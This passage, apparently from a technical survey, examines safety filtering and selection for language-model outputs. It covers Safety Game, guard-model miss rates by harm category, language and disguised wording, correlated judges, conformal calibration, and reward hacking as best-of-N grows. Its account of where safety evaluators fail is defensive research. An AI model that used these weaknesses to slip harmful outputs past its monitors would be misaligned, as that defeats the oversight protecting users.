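LARA limits the average cost over all prompts, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset dangerous answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, an answer is safe if its cost is 0 or less, and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe.

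The problem also appeared in Peng and colleagues' training experiments. One model had an average cost below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because it already met that limit. The researchers replaced the cost c with max(c, 0), which counts unsafe answers in full and gives no credit for being safer than necessary. Training with this cost reduced the number of unsafe answers.

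An operator could presumably make the same change in best-of-N and select by r − λ max(c, 0). An answer far below the limit would then no longer offset one above it when the operator calibrates λ. But an unsafe answer with a high enough r could still be selected, because λ is finite.

A filter avoids this compensation by applying its threshold to every candidate. But drawing more candidates can make the filter more likely to return an unsafe answer that the evaluator wrongly passed, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*.

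### Safety Game

Safety Game, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a risk budget to each prompt separately. It works as follows:

1. **Collect.** Gather a set of candidates and add a fallback, such as a refusal.
2. **Score.** Give every candidate, including the fallback, a helpfulness score h and a risk score s.
3. **Compare with the fallback.** For each candidate i, calculate the extra helpfulness Mᵢ = hᵢ − h_fallback and the extra risk Δᵢ = sᵢ − s_fallback.
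4. **Optimise.** Find the probabilities πᵢ that maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ while keeping Σ πᵢΔᵢ at or below the budget T.
5. **Return.** Draw one candidate with these probabilities. If no lottery meets the budget, return the fallback.

Step 4 is a *linear program*, a problem whose objective and limits are all weighted sums. Standard software solves one of this size almost instantly. With a single risk limit, at least one optimal lottery uses at most two candidates, like the mixture of B and C above.

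The name comes from how Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule. They treat each exchange as a game in which the system does not know whether the user means well, so it must commit to one lottery that works in either case. They take the fallback as the cautious baseline and borrow the principle, from games with hidden information, that a player who departs from such a baseline to exploit an opponent should not become easier to exploit.

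They list measuring scores relative to the fallback as one of the method's main design choices, but subtracting the same number from every candidate's helpfulness score doesn't change which lottery is best. The subtraction only affects the risk limit, which becomes T plus the fallback's own risk score. The limit is therefore looser for prompts where the evaluator considers even the refusal risky.

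The choice to mix candidates matters more. Mixing lets the rule return a borderline candidate some of the time if safer ones offset its risk, but it can also favour a dangerous candidate over a moderate one. Suppose C had a helpfulness of only 0.55 and the risk budget were 0.15. Always returning C would meet the budget, but returning D one time in six and B otherwise has the same average risk and a slightly higher average helpfulness of 0.57, so the linear program would select that mix. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that a system needing repeatable results could always return the most probable candidate. In the original example, that means always returning C, whose risk of 0.15 exceeds the budget of 0.10.

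Another complication is that the default scores are logarithms of probabilities. If a lottery gives equal weight to an answer with a risk of 0.0001 and one with a risk of 0.5, the average risk is 25%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.7%. On a log scale, one extremely safe candidate can therefore make a lottery look much safer than it is.

### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the rule tolerates limited scoring errors. If every risk score is within ε of the true value, each difference from the fallback's score is off by at most 2ε, because both scores can be wrong. Lowering the budget from T to T − 2ε therefore keeps the true average extra risk at or below T. In the ibuprofen example, a budget of 0.10 leaves 0.09 for extra risk. An ε of 0.02 lowers this to 0.05, and the share of C in the mixture falls from 55% to 18%.

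The proof requires the bound to hold for every candidate, so one large evaluator error can make ε very large. If an answer is certainly harmful but the evaluator rates its risk at 1%, the error on the log scale is 4.6, and the budget has to fall by twice that, or 9.2. In the Safety Game experiments, a budget of −10 made the rule behave almost exactly like choosing the candidate with the highest safety score. Protecting against errors of that size would therefore remove most of the reason for using Safety Game.

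The guarantee also applies only to the hard limit. For three of their four benchmarks, the researchers report using a softer version in which the penalty rises smoothly around the budget. This version handles noisy scores better, but it can exceed the budget when the gain in helpfulness is large enough.

### Scores under strict black-box access

By default, Safety Game asks the reference model whether each candidate answers the request well and whether it is harmful. It computes scores from the token probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers. Strict black-box access does not provide these probabilities, so a separate classifier or judge has to score the candidates instead.

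Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested Llama Guard as the measure of risk but kept the token-based score for helpfulness, so that test still needed the reference model's probabilities as well as the finished answers. In a separate test on everyday prompts, a second language model rated helpfulness from 1 to 3, which removes the remaining need for those probabilities.

Another option is to ask the reference model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but this estimates small risks poorly. Even if all 20 out of 20 answers are NO, the probability of YES could plausibly be as high as 14%.

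### How well Safety Game performed

The main experiments covered five language models and four benchmarks. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that their method had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 14 of the 20 combinations, including two ties. Each of these results is based on a single measure, such as the share of correct multiple-choice answers, so "trade-off" describes the overall pattern better than it describes any individual result.

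The clearest gains came on SafetyBench, which has more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions about safety. Safety Game scored highest with four of the five models. With LLaMA-2-7B, it answered 54.8% correctly, compared with 45.7% for the next-best method. On HHH, which has 221 questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

One win on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is doubtful. Safety Game scored 51.4% with Llama 3.2 1B in the main results. In a follow-up test, a linear penalty also scored 51.4% but returned the fallback on 38% of the questions. The smooth version, which the researchers say they used for the main results, scored 43.7% in that follow-up, below the best rival's 46.6%.

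SORRY-Bench measures safety most directly. It contains 440 unsafe requests with 16 responses each, and people have labelled every response as a refusal or harmful help. The responses are fixed, so the language model only supplies the scores for choosing among them. The table shows how often each method was expected to choose harmful help.

| Model supplying the scores | Best rival | Safety Game |
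|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0% | 41.5% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the best competing method was much safer than Safety Game because it mostly chose flat refusals, whereas Safety Game chose more informative ones. With Llama 3.2 1B, Safety Game did worse than every competing method, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poorly calibrated scores.

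The competing methods in these 20 comparisons rank candidates by the model's estimates of their likelihood or correctness, and none of these methods has a safety filter. Beating them suggests that explicit risk scores are useful, but it doesn't show that a linear program uses those scores better than a simple threshold.

### Does the rule or the scorer produce the gain?

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the improvement to how the method chooses among answers, not to more accurate judgments of risk. To test this, they ran three selection rules on SORRY-Bench using the same Llama-Guard-3-8B risk scores. Another language model rated the chosen refusals from 1 (a flat refusal) to 3 (an informative one).

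| Rule | Safe responses chosen, out of 440 | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest safety score | 436 | 1.99 |
| Filter at 0.5, then rank | 284 | 2.02 |
| Safety Game, T = −2 | 419 | 2.11 |

With the same scores, the choice of selection rule clearly matters. Choosing the response with the highest safety score was safest, while Safety Game was slightly less safe but produced better refusals. All of the benchmark's requests call for a refusal, so it hardly measures the safety-only rule's main fault, which is refusing harmless requests.

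A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also tried stricter ones. They report that the best filter chose 338 safe responses, 81 fewer than Safety Game. Llama Guard had scored the safe candidates for those 81 prompts above 0.1, so the strictest filter discarded them. They argue that no threshold could recover these candidates, because only a limit on the average score can accept a borderline candidate.

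The paper's table conflicts with the figure of 81. It lists 392 safe responses for the strictest filter, which reduces the gap to 27. It also gives that filter an expected rate of harmful choices of 10.9%, lower than Safety Game's 15.5%. Some of the other numbers are also inconsistent. The rule that always returns the safest-scoring candidate chose a safe response 436 times out of 440, a failure rate of 0.9%, but its reported rate of harmful choices is 15.7%.

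The experiment does not establish that no threshold can match Safety Game. The strictest threshold tried was 0.1, and the number of safe responses was still rising as the threshold fell, from 284 at 0.5 to 392 at 0.1. If the filter returned the safest candidate whenever none passed, lowering the threshold far enough would make it identical to the safety-only rule, which chose 436 safe responses.

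Safety Game's result depends heavily on its budget, T. It chose 419 safe responses at T = −2, 365 at T = −1 and 262 at T = 0. The theory assumes a budget of zero or more, which the fallback always meets because its extra risk is zero. At T = −2, the fallback exceeds the budget, but the algorithm still returns it when nothing else qualifies. Safety Game therefore got its 419 safe responses under a stricter rule than the theory describes, one that requires other answers to score as much safer than the fallback.

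The scorer also makes a large difference. In the main SORRY-Bench results, with the same rule and responses, Safety Game's rate of harmful choices ranged from 5.1% to 41.5% depending on which model supplied the scores. Adding random noise to Llama Guard's scores had a smaller effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale reduced the number of safe choices from 419 to 381, and a standard deviation of 5 reduced it to 336. But random errors partly cancel out across candidates, and the errors of a classifier that consistently misjudges one kind of harmful answer would not cancel out this way. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on 75.1% of the responses in this test and passed 903 of the 2,139 that people labelled as harmful.

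## How far can the safety evaluator be trusted?

In the Safety Game test, Llama Guard's false acceptance rate, a, was 0.42. The risk of returning an output that the evaluator has accepted depends on this rate and also on how often the reference model produces unsafe outputs for the prompt.

### How often an accepted output is unsafe

Take one draw for a prompt with unsafe rate u. With probability ua, the draw is unsafe and the evaluator accepts it. With probability (1 − u)(1 − b), where b is the false rejection rate, the draw is safe and the evaluator accepts it. The unsafe share among accepted outputs is therefore

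ua / (ua + (1 − u)(1 − b))

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, this share is 1.4% when u = 0.2, 5.3% when u = 0.5, 33% when u = 0.9 and 85% when u = 0.99. The same evaluator is therefore far less dependable on prompts that usually lead to unsafe outputs.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by a/(1 − b), which is 1/18 here. At u = 0.2, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:72. At u = 0.9, they fall from 9:1 to 1:2, so one in three accepted outputs is unsafe. Reducing that share to 1% would take an evaluator with a false acceptance rate of about 0.001, one-fiftieth of the rate used here.

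Drawing again after each rejection doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe. Let p be the probability that the evaluator accepts a draw. The probability that the first acceptance comes at draw k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the probability that it comes at draw k and the output is unsafe is (1 − p)^(k−1) × ua. Dividing the second by the first gives ua/p for every k. The table shows the effect of extra draws at u = 0.9.

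| Draws allowed | Requests answered | Requests that get an unsafe answer | Unsafe share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| 32 | 99.0% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

When the system draws more samples, it returns a fallback less often and an answer more often, and a third of those answers are unsafe. The unsafe share stays at a third only if the system returns the first accepted sample, since ranking the accepted samples by helpfulness can raise it.

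### What a long run of rejections means

For a single prompt, the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe is the same on every draw. But an operator doesn't know the prompt's u, and repeated rejections are evidence that it is high. Suppose again that 90% of prompts have u = 0.01 and 10% have u = 0.9. Across this mix, 0.6% of the outputs accepted on the first draw are unsafe, compared with 4% on the second and 30% on the fourth. The share rises because almost all the prompts with u = 0.01 already have an accepted output by the fourth draw.

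In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while selecting mathematical reasoning solutions to train a model on. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and an automatic verifier compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a passing solution, leaving out those where the first two attempts both passed. Three mathematicians with PhDs checked 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from, and two language models checked 1,000 from each. The table shows the share of passing solutions that each checker judged to be wrong.

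| Checker | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, though the middle figure is uncertain because each group has only 100 solutions. The starting level is probably high because the verifier checks only final answers, so it passes correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The same selection effect should appear in safety filtering, but we cannot tell from mathematics data how large it would be.

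An operator who knows the rate a at which the evaluator accepts unsafe outputs and the rate b at which it rejects safe ones can estimate the unsafe fraction u of all outputs from the acceptance rate p, as u = (1 − b − p)/(1 − b − a). Rao and colleagues use this estimate for the case b = 0. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, an acceptance rate of 13.5% implies u = 0.9. An acceptance rate of 5% implies u = 1, so even the accepted outputs are probably all unsafe. It may therefore be better to return the fallback after a few rejections than to keep sampling until an output passes.

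### Measured error rates

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 23 evaluators on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless outputs. Some of the evaluators were guard models (classifiers built for safety), and others were general language models given a short instruction. None of the three researchers sells a guard model. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to their measurements.

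| Evaluator | Harmful outputs passed (a) | Harmless outputs rejected (b) | Unsafe share of accepted, u = 0.2 | Unsafe share of accepted, u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general model) | 3.9% | 6.9% | 1% | 27% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 4.2% | 0.0% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general model) | 8.7% | 0.0% | 2% | 44% |
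| Llama Guard 4 12B | 17.7% | 2.7% | 4% | 62% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.1% | 0.7% | 7% | 73% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.0% | 0.0% | 17% | 88% |

Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are the older guards that researchers most often use for comparison, and both do much worse than the best guards. ShieldGemma-2B passed most harmful outputs and rejected no harmless ones, so its threshold may have been too lenient.

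These rates are probably optimistic. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, where wrongful rejections are most likely. All the harmful outputs came from one uncensored model, and paraphrasing then removed some of its hedges, which probably made the harm easier to spot.

*RealGuard* (2026) reports that, on a mix of five other benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 found only 52.5% of harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 found 53.6%. Both rates are much closer to the 58% that Llama Guard 3 found in the Safety Game test than to the 82% that Llama Guard 4 found in BELLS-O.

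A single guard's error rates can also vary widely between datasets. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their own guard with the same decision rule on every dataset. It missed 6.4% of harmful responses on XSTest-Response and 30.1% on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial conversations. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless responses on WildGuardTest and 27.0% on Aegis 2.0. An operator therefore cannot assume that an evaluator's published values of a and b will hold for other prompts.

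Some of the measured error comes from the benchmarks. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy, with some overlap.

When the evaluator is a prompted language model, its accuracy also depends on the instruction. In a test on harmful and harmless requests, Waibl and colleagues found that a longer, policy-style instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

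**Harm categories.** The next table shows the share of harmful outputs that evaluators passed in six of the ten BELLS-O categories. Each category has 100 outputs, so differences of a few points between individual evaluators mean little.

| Category | Average of 23 evaluators | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | GPT-5.2 | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 28.5% | 16% | 17.4% | 57% | 98% |
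| Scams and manipulation | 22.1% | 10% | 10.8% | 47% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 13.6% | 9% | 4.8% | 11% | 64% |
| Hacking and malware | 10.1% | 1% | 2.0% | 10% | 100% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 6.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 5% | 78% |
| Violence and weapons | 4.7% | 1% | 0.2% | 6% | 43% |

Evaluators miss harmful content most often in categories where the wording is ordinary and the harm lies in the purpose, as in a persuasive message that is part of a scam. An overall miss rate doesn't show this variation. Llama Guard 4's overall rate is 17.7%, but it filters weapons content reasonably well and passes almost half of the manipulative content.

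**Languages.** Lenin and colleagues compiled F1 scores for guards on English responses and on responses in 17 languages. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a guard finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Guard | English, average of six benchmarks | 17 languages, PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 72.9 | 74.1 |
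| Llama Guard 4 12B | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 65.6 | 50.4 |

The two columns come from different benchmarks, so language is not the only cause of the drop. But WildGuard loses 18 points while Qwen3Guard loses 6, and PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages, loses none. Training data in the relevant languages helps, but an average over 17 languages can still hide one in which a guard barely works.

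**Adversarial text.** Some users disguise harmful requests to get them past a filter. On plainly worded requests in BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected 92.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On disguised requests, it detected 74.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 29.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 still detected about 90% of the harmful requests when they were disguised, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 15.9%. For one type of disguise, the median evaluator detected only 11.6% of harmful requests. These tests used requests rather than outputs. An evaluator that reads the output may still catch the harm, because a disguised request can lead to a plainly harmful answer.

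### Why several judges can fail together

One way to guard against an evaluator's mistakes is to require approval from three evaluators. Suppose each accepts an unsafe output with probability a = 0.05 and rejects a safe one with probability b = 0.1. If their errors are independent, all three accept an unsafe output with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but at least one rejects a safe output 27% of the time.

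Now suppose that all three evaluators miss the same 4% of unsafe outputs, and that each independently misses about 1% of the rest. Each evaluator still has a = 0.05 when tested alone, but the three together have a = 0.04. At u = 0.9, if their false rejections are independent, 33% of the outputs that all three accept are unsafe, the same as with one evaluator, because the two extra evaluators remove about the same share of safe outputs as of unsafe ones.

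The BELLS-O results suggest that evaluators have overlapping weaknesses, since even the best ones do worst on cheating and manipulation. The results don't show whether evaluators miss the same individual outputs, which is what matters for a panel. One reason to expect shared misses is that some evaluators have the same base model. *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 as the base for versions of both Llama Guard 3 and NemotronGuard, and Qwen 3 as the base for both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. An operator who wants independent errors should choose evaluators that differ in base model, training data and method, and then measure on labelled outputs how often they fail together.

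An evaluator can also make the same error on every candidate for a prompt. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their guard based its judgments mostly on the prompt rather than the response. When given a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without reading further. In best-of-N sampling, such an evaluator tends to accept or reject the whole batch, so drawing more candidates helps very little.

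Lenin and colleagues corrected this by adding 106,043 responses, in which every safe response had an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt. The guard's average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote the safe and unsafe versions. The guard then judged 88% of the test pairs correctly, but its benchmark score hardly changed. They think it had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

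A model that judges its own outputs can repeat its errors when judging. If the reference model suggests mixing two cleaners because it doesn't know that they produce a toxic gas, it will probably also rate the suggestion as safe. Testing it on other models' outputs can therefore underestimate its false acceptance rate on its own mistakes. A misleading prompt can also affect both the model's answer and its judgement of that answer. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh defend self-evaluation by citing evidence that models often recognise a bad answer more reliably than they write a good one. However, they treat self-ratings as noisy measurements and cite work in which self-evaluation failed under adversarial conditions.

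An evaluator can also look better than it is when the test data comes from a related model. In an early run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B scored about 97%, far ahead of the other evaluators. The benchmark's synthetic requests came from an uncensored version of another Mistral model. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase them, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other evaluator's score changed materially.

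### What formal checkers can express

A formal checker avoids these shared blind spots for any rule that someone can state exactly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and says that the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival if the trip involves a flight. A language model translates the request into logical rules and extracts the facts from the agent's record: a total cost of $750, arrival on 16 March and hotel check-in on 15 March. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements hold, then confirms that the cost is within budget but rejects the booking because check-in comes before arrival.

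If the facts and rules are correct, the verdict is certain, and no persuasive explanation from the agent can change it. The difficulty is getting them right. In this example, the user asked to check in on the day of arrival, but the formal rule accepts any date on or after it, so a hotel booking that started four days late would pass. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of their remaining errors to translating the request into formal rules and extracting the facts.

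The FORMALJUDGE paper reports that its method was more accurate than language-model judges in every comparison. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests for agents that use tools, a plain judge scored 58.0% on GPT-4o's actions. Giving the judge organised facts raised this to 62.3%, and FORMALJUDGE reached 77.3%. Judges may therefore make errors partly because they combine facts incorrectly.

Formal rules work well for spending limits, dates, permissions and forbidden commands. To judge whether a message is manipulative, one can ask a language model and pass its yes-or-no answer to a solver, but the proof then depends on that answer being correct. For an agent, it makes sense to use formal checks for the exact limits and a learned judge for the rest.

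### Choosing a threshold

Most learned evaluators produce a score, and the operator decides which scores count as safe. This choice determines a and b. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, has a middle category, "controversial". In BELLS-O, the guard missed 4.2% of harmful outputs when this category was counted as harmful and 11.2% when it was counted as safe.

To calibrate a threshold, an operator collects outputs from the system's own prompts, has people label them, and calculates a and b at each possible threshold. A stricter threshold lowers a and raises b. The operator then picks a threshold and tests it on labelled outputs that weren't used to choose it. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would have inflated their average score by about three points. A deployed guard could not achieve that gain because the next request could be of any kind.

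Establishing a low error rate requires many labeled examples. If an evaluator catches all of 300 unsafe examples, its actual false acceptance rate could still plausibly be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 unsafe examples with no misses.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods turn this kind of calibration into a guarantee. Suppose an operator has risk scores for 199 unsafe outputs, where a higher score means more danger, and wants the evaluator to accept at most 5% of unsafe outputs. The operator accepts only new outputs that score below the tenth-lowest of the 199 scores. If a new unsafe output comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands among the ten lowest and is accepted is 10/200, or 5%.

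The guarantee does not depend on how good the evaluator is. If the evaluator is poor, the threshold becomes so strict that the system also rejects most safe outputs.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe two recent methods that calibrate such decisions. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung and colleagues, 2025) sets a confidence threshold below which a judge defers. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) switches between a helpful policy and a cautious one, with guarantees that don't depend on the data's distribution. Like LARA's limit on average cost, both methods are calibrated for a population of prompts, so a system that meets a 5% failure limit overall can still fail on 50% of a rare kind of prompt.

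In the example, the guarantee also covers only a, so the share of unsafe outputs among the accepted ones still depends on u. The guarantee applies to a randomly drawn unsafe output, whereas best-of-N returns a selected one. To get a guarantee for the whole system, an operator has to calibrate on the outputs that the system returns, with the same N and selection rule.

The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts change, because new outputs no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 missed 6% of violent content and 47% of manipulative content. If 90% of the harmful outputs are violent and 10% are manipulative, it would miss about 10% of them overall. With an even split, the same guard at the same threshold would miss 26.5%. Harder prompts also raise u, which increases the unsafe share of accepted outputs even if a stays the same.

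Setting a separate threshold for each harm category or language protects against changes in how often each one appears, provided that each has enough labels and the system can identify which one applies. A falling acceptance rate is a useful warning of a shift and needs no labels. But calibration on past traffic gives no guarantee against an attacker who keeps searching for prompts that get past the evaluator, because the attacker is deliberately creating a new shift.

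### Scoring the results with a different judge

Apart from the fallback, a filter returns only outputs that the evaluator has accepted. If the same evaluator then measures the system's safety with the same threshold, it will find no unsafe outputs. Suppose 90% of the model's outputs are unsafe, and the evaluator accepts 5% of unsafe outputs and rejects 10% of safe ones. The measured unsafe rate would be 0%, even though a third of the accepted outputs would be unsafe. Measuring how much selection improves safety therefore requires an evaluator that wasn't used for selection.

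A second judge is not independent of the first just because it has a different name. In the earlier example, where 4 of the 5 percentage points of missed outputs come from a shared blind spot, a second judge would catch only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs that the first missed. The mathematics experiment shows how far model judges can differ from human experts in practice. The share of solutions that the two language models marked wrong was roughly half the mathematicians' figure or less.

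The accuracy reported for FORMALJUDGE in its main comparison is agreement with a panel that includes the judge's own model. The reference labels came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge. All the competing methods used the same judge, so the comparison between them is more informative than the absolute scores, but neither measures how often people would agree with the verdicts.

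Human labels on a random sample of returned outputs are the best check on the evaluator, although people also make mistakes and disagree over policy. The sample needs enough difficult prompts, and their results should be reported separately. With 100 labelled outputs, the margin of error can be as large as 10 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a failure rate of 33% but can't distinguish 1% from 3%.

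## Can drawing more candidates make the output less safe?

Drawing more candidates can make the output less safe if the scorer overrates some rare bad outputs. In an example with invented numbers, the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 94.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

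If a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is dangerous, best-of-N will return a dangerous answer whenever the batch contains one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N, which rises as more candidates are drawn.

| N | Average score | Average true quality | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.4% |
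| 16 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 64.1% |

Average true quality peaks at about 60 candidates. By then nearly every batch contains a good answer, so further draws mostly add chances of drawing the dangerous one. The average score keeps rising, so an operator who watched only the score would think the output was still improving. This is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The share of dangerous answers grows from the first extra draw, long before average quality starts to fall.

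*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the reward model overrated.

### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for later experiments. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, because measuring the true quality of thousands of outputs would have required many human judgments. They trained other reward models on the gold model's labels, used these imperfect copies to select outputs, and then scored the selected outputs with the gold model.

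The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then levelled off or fell. Even the rise is slow for best-of-N. Going from 16 to 256 candidates takes sixteen times the computation but raises the KL bound only from 1.84 to 4.55 nats, which makes the gain in gold score only 1.6 times as large. Reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Larger policies (the models producing the outputs) gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

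How far one can safely go depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons used for training, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The best of n normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average, so no selection method can gain more than that from the data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, the useful N grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

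The counting argument oversimplifies, because real reward models do generalise to responses they were not trained on, but the formula still fitted the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The square-root-of-log form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. More data helps slowly, since doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 3%.

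### How much an imperfect reward model must cost

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Audrey Huang and colleagues study how close any selection method can get to the best achievable quality, which they find depends on two quantities.

The squared reward error, ε², is the average of (score − true quality)² over ordinary draws from the reference model. In the example it is 0.001, because an error of 1 occurs once in 1,000 draws.

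The *coverage coefficient*, C, describes how far the reference model is from an ideal selector π*:

C = E[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], averaged over answers y that π* returns

The coefficient C is the factor by which the ideal selector raises the probability of the answers it returns. If the selector always returned one of the good answers in the example, each would become 20 times as likely, so C would be 20. When the ideal selector keeps the wanted answers and drops the rest, C is 1 divided by the coverage defined earlier, so a high C means poor coverage.

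Huang and colleagues prove that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a loss of quality below ¼√(Cε²), which is 0.035 for C = 20 and ε² = 0.001. This is because ε² averages the error over ordinary draws, but the errors might all be in the few answers that the ideal selector favours, and no method can tell from samples and scores whether they are.

For best-of-N, with quality measured from 0 to 1 and constant factors left out, the loss is at most

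C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch more often contains an output as good as the one the ideal selector would return. The second term grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to include rare outputs on which the reward model may be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does increase with √N, so this growth is not just the result of a loose bound.

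An operator who knew C and ε could choose N to balance the two terms, which would make the loss about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. The lower bound has the exponent 1/2 instead of 1/3, so if better training cut ε² by a factor of 1,000, the bound would fall by a factor of about 32 but the loss of best-of-N by a factor of only 10. In general, best-of-N falls short of the optimum even at its best N.

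Best-of-N does much better when the ideal selector doesn't raise any one answer's probability much more than the average answer's. This is the case whenever every answer is either right or wrong, because the ideal selector then raises the probability of all the right answers equally. An N of about C log(1/ε) is then nearly optimal. This gives 69 in the example, close to the true peak at about 60. However, operators rarely know C or ε for a given prompt.

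### Selecting with less confidence in the top score

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which controls both how many candidates there are and how strongly the scores count. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each candidate the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cutoff. The procedure is:

1. **Score.** Draw N candidates and score them.
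2. **Set the cutoff.** Find the λ at which the weights average 1.
3. **Accept or reject.** Go through the candidates in order and accept each with probability w divided by the largest weight possible.
4. **Return.** Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one further draw.

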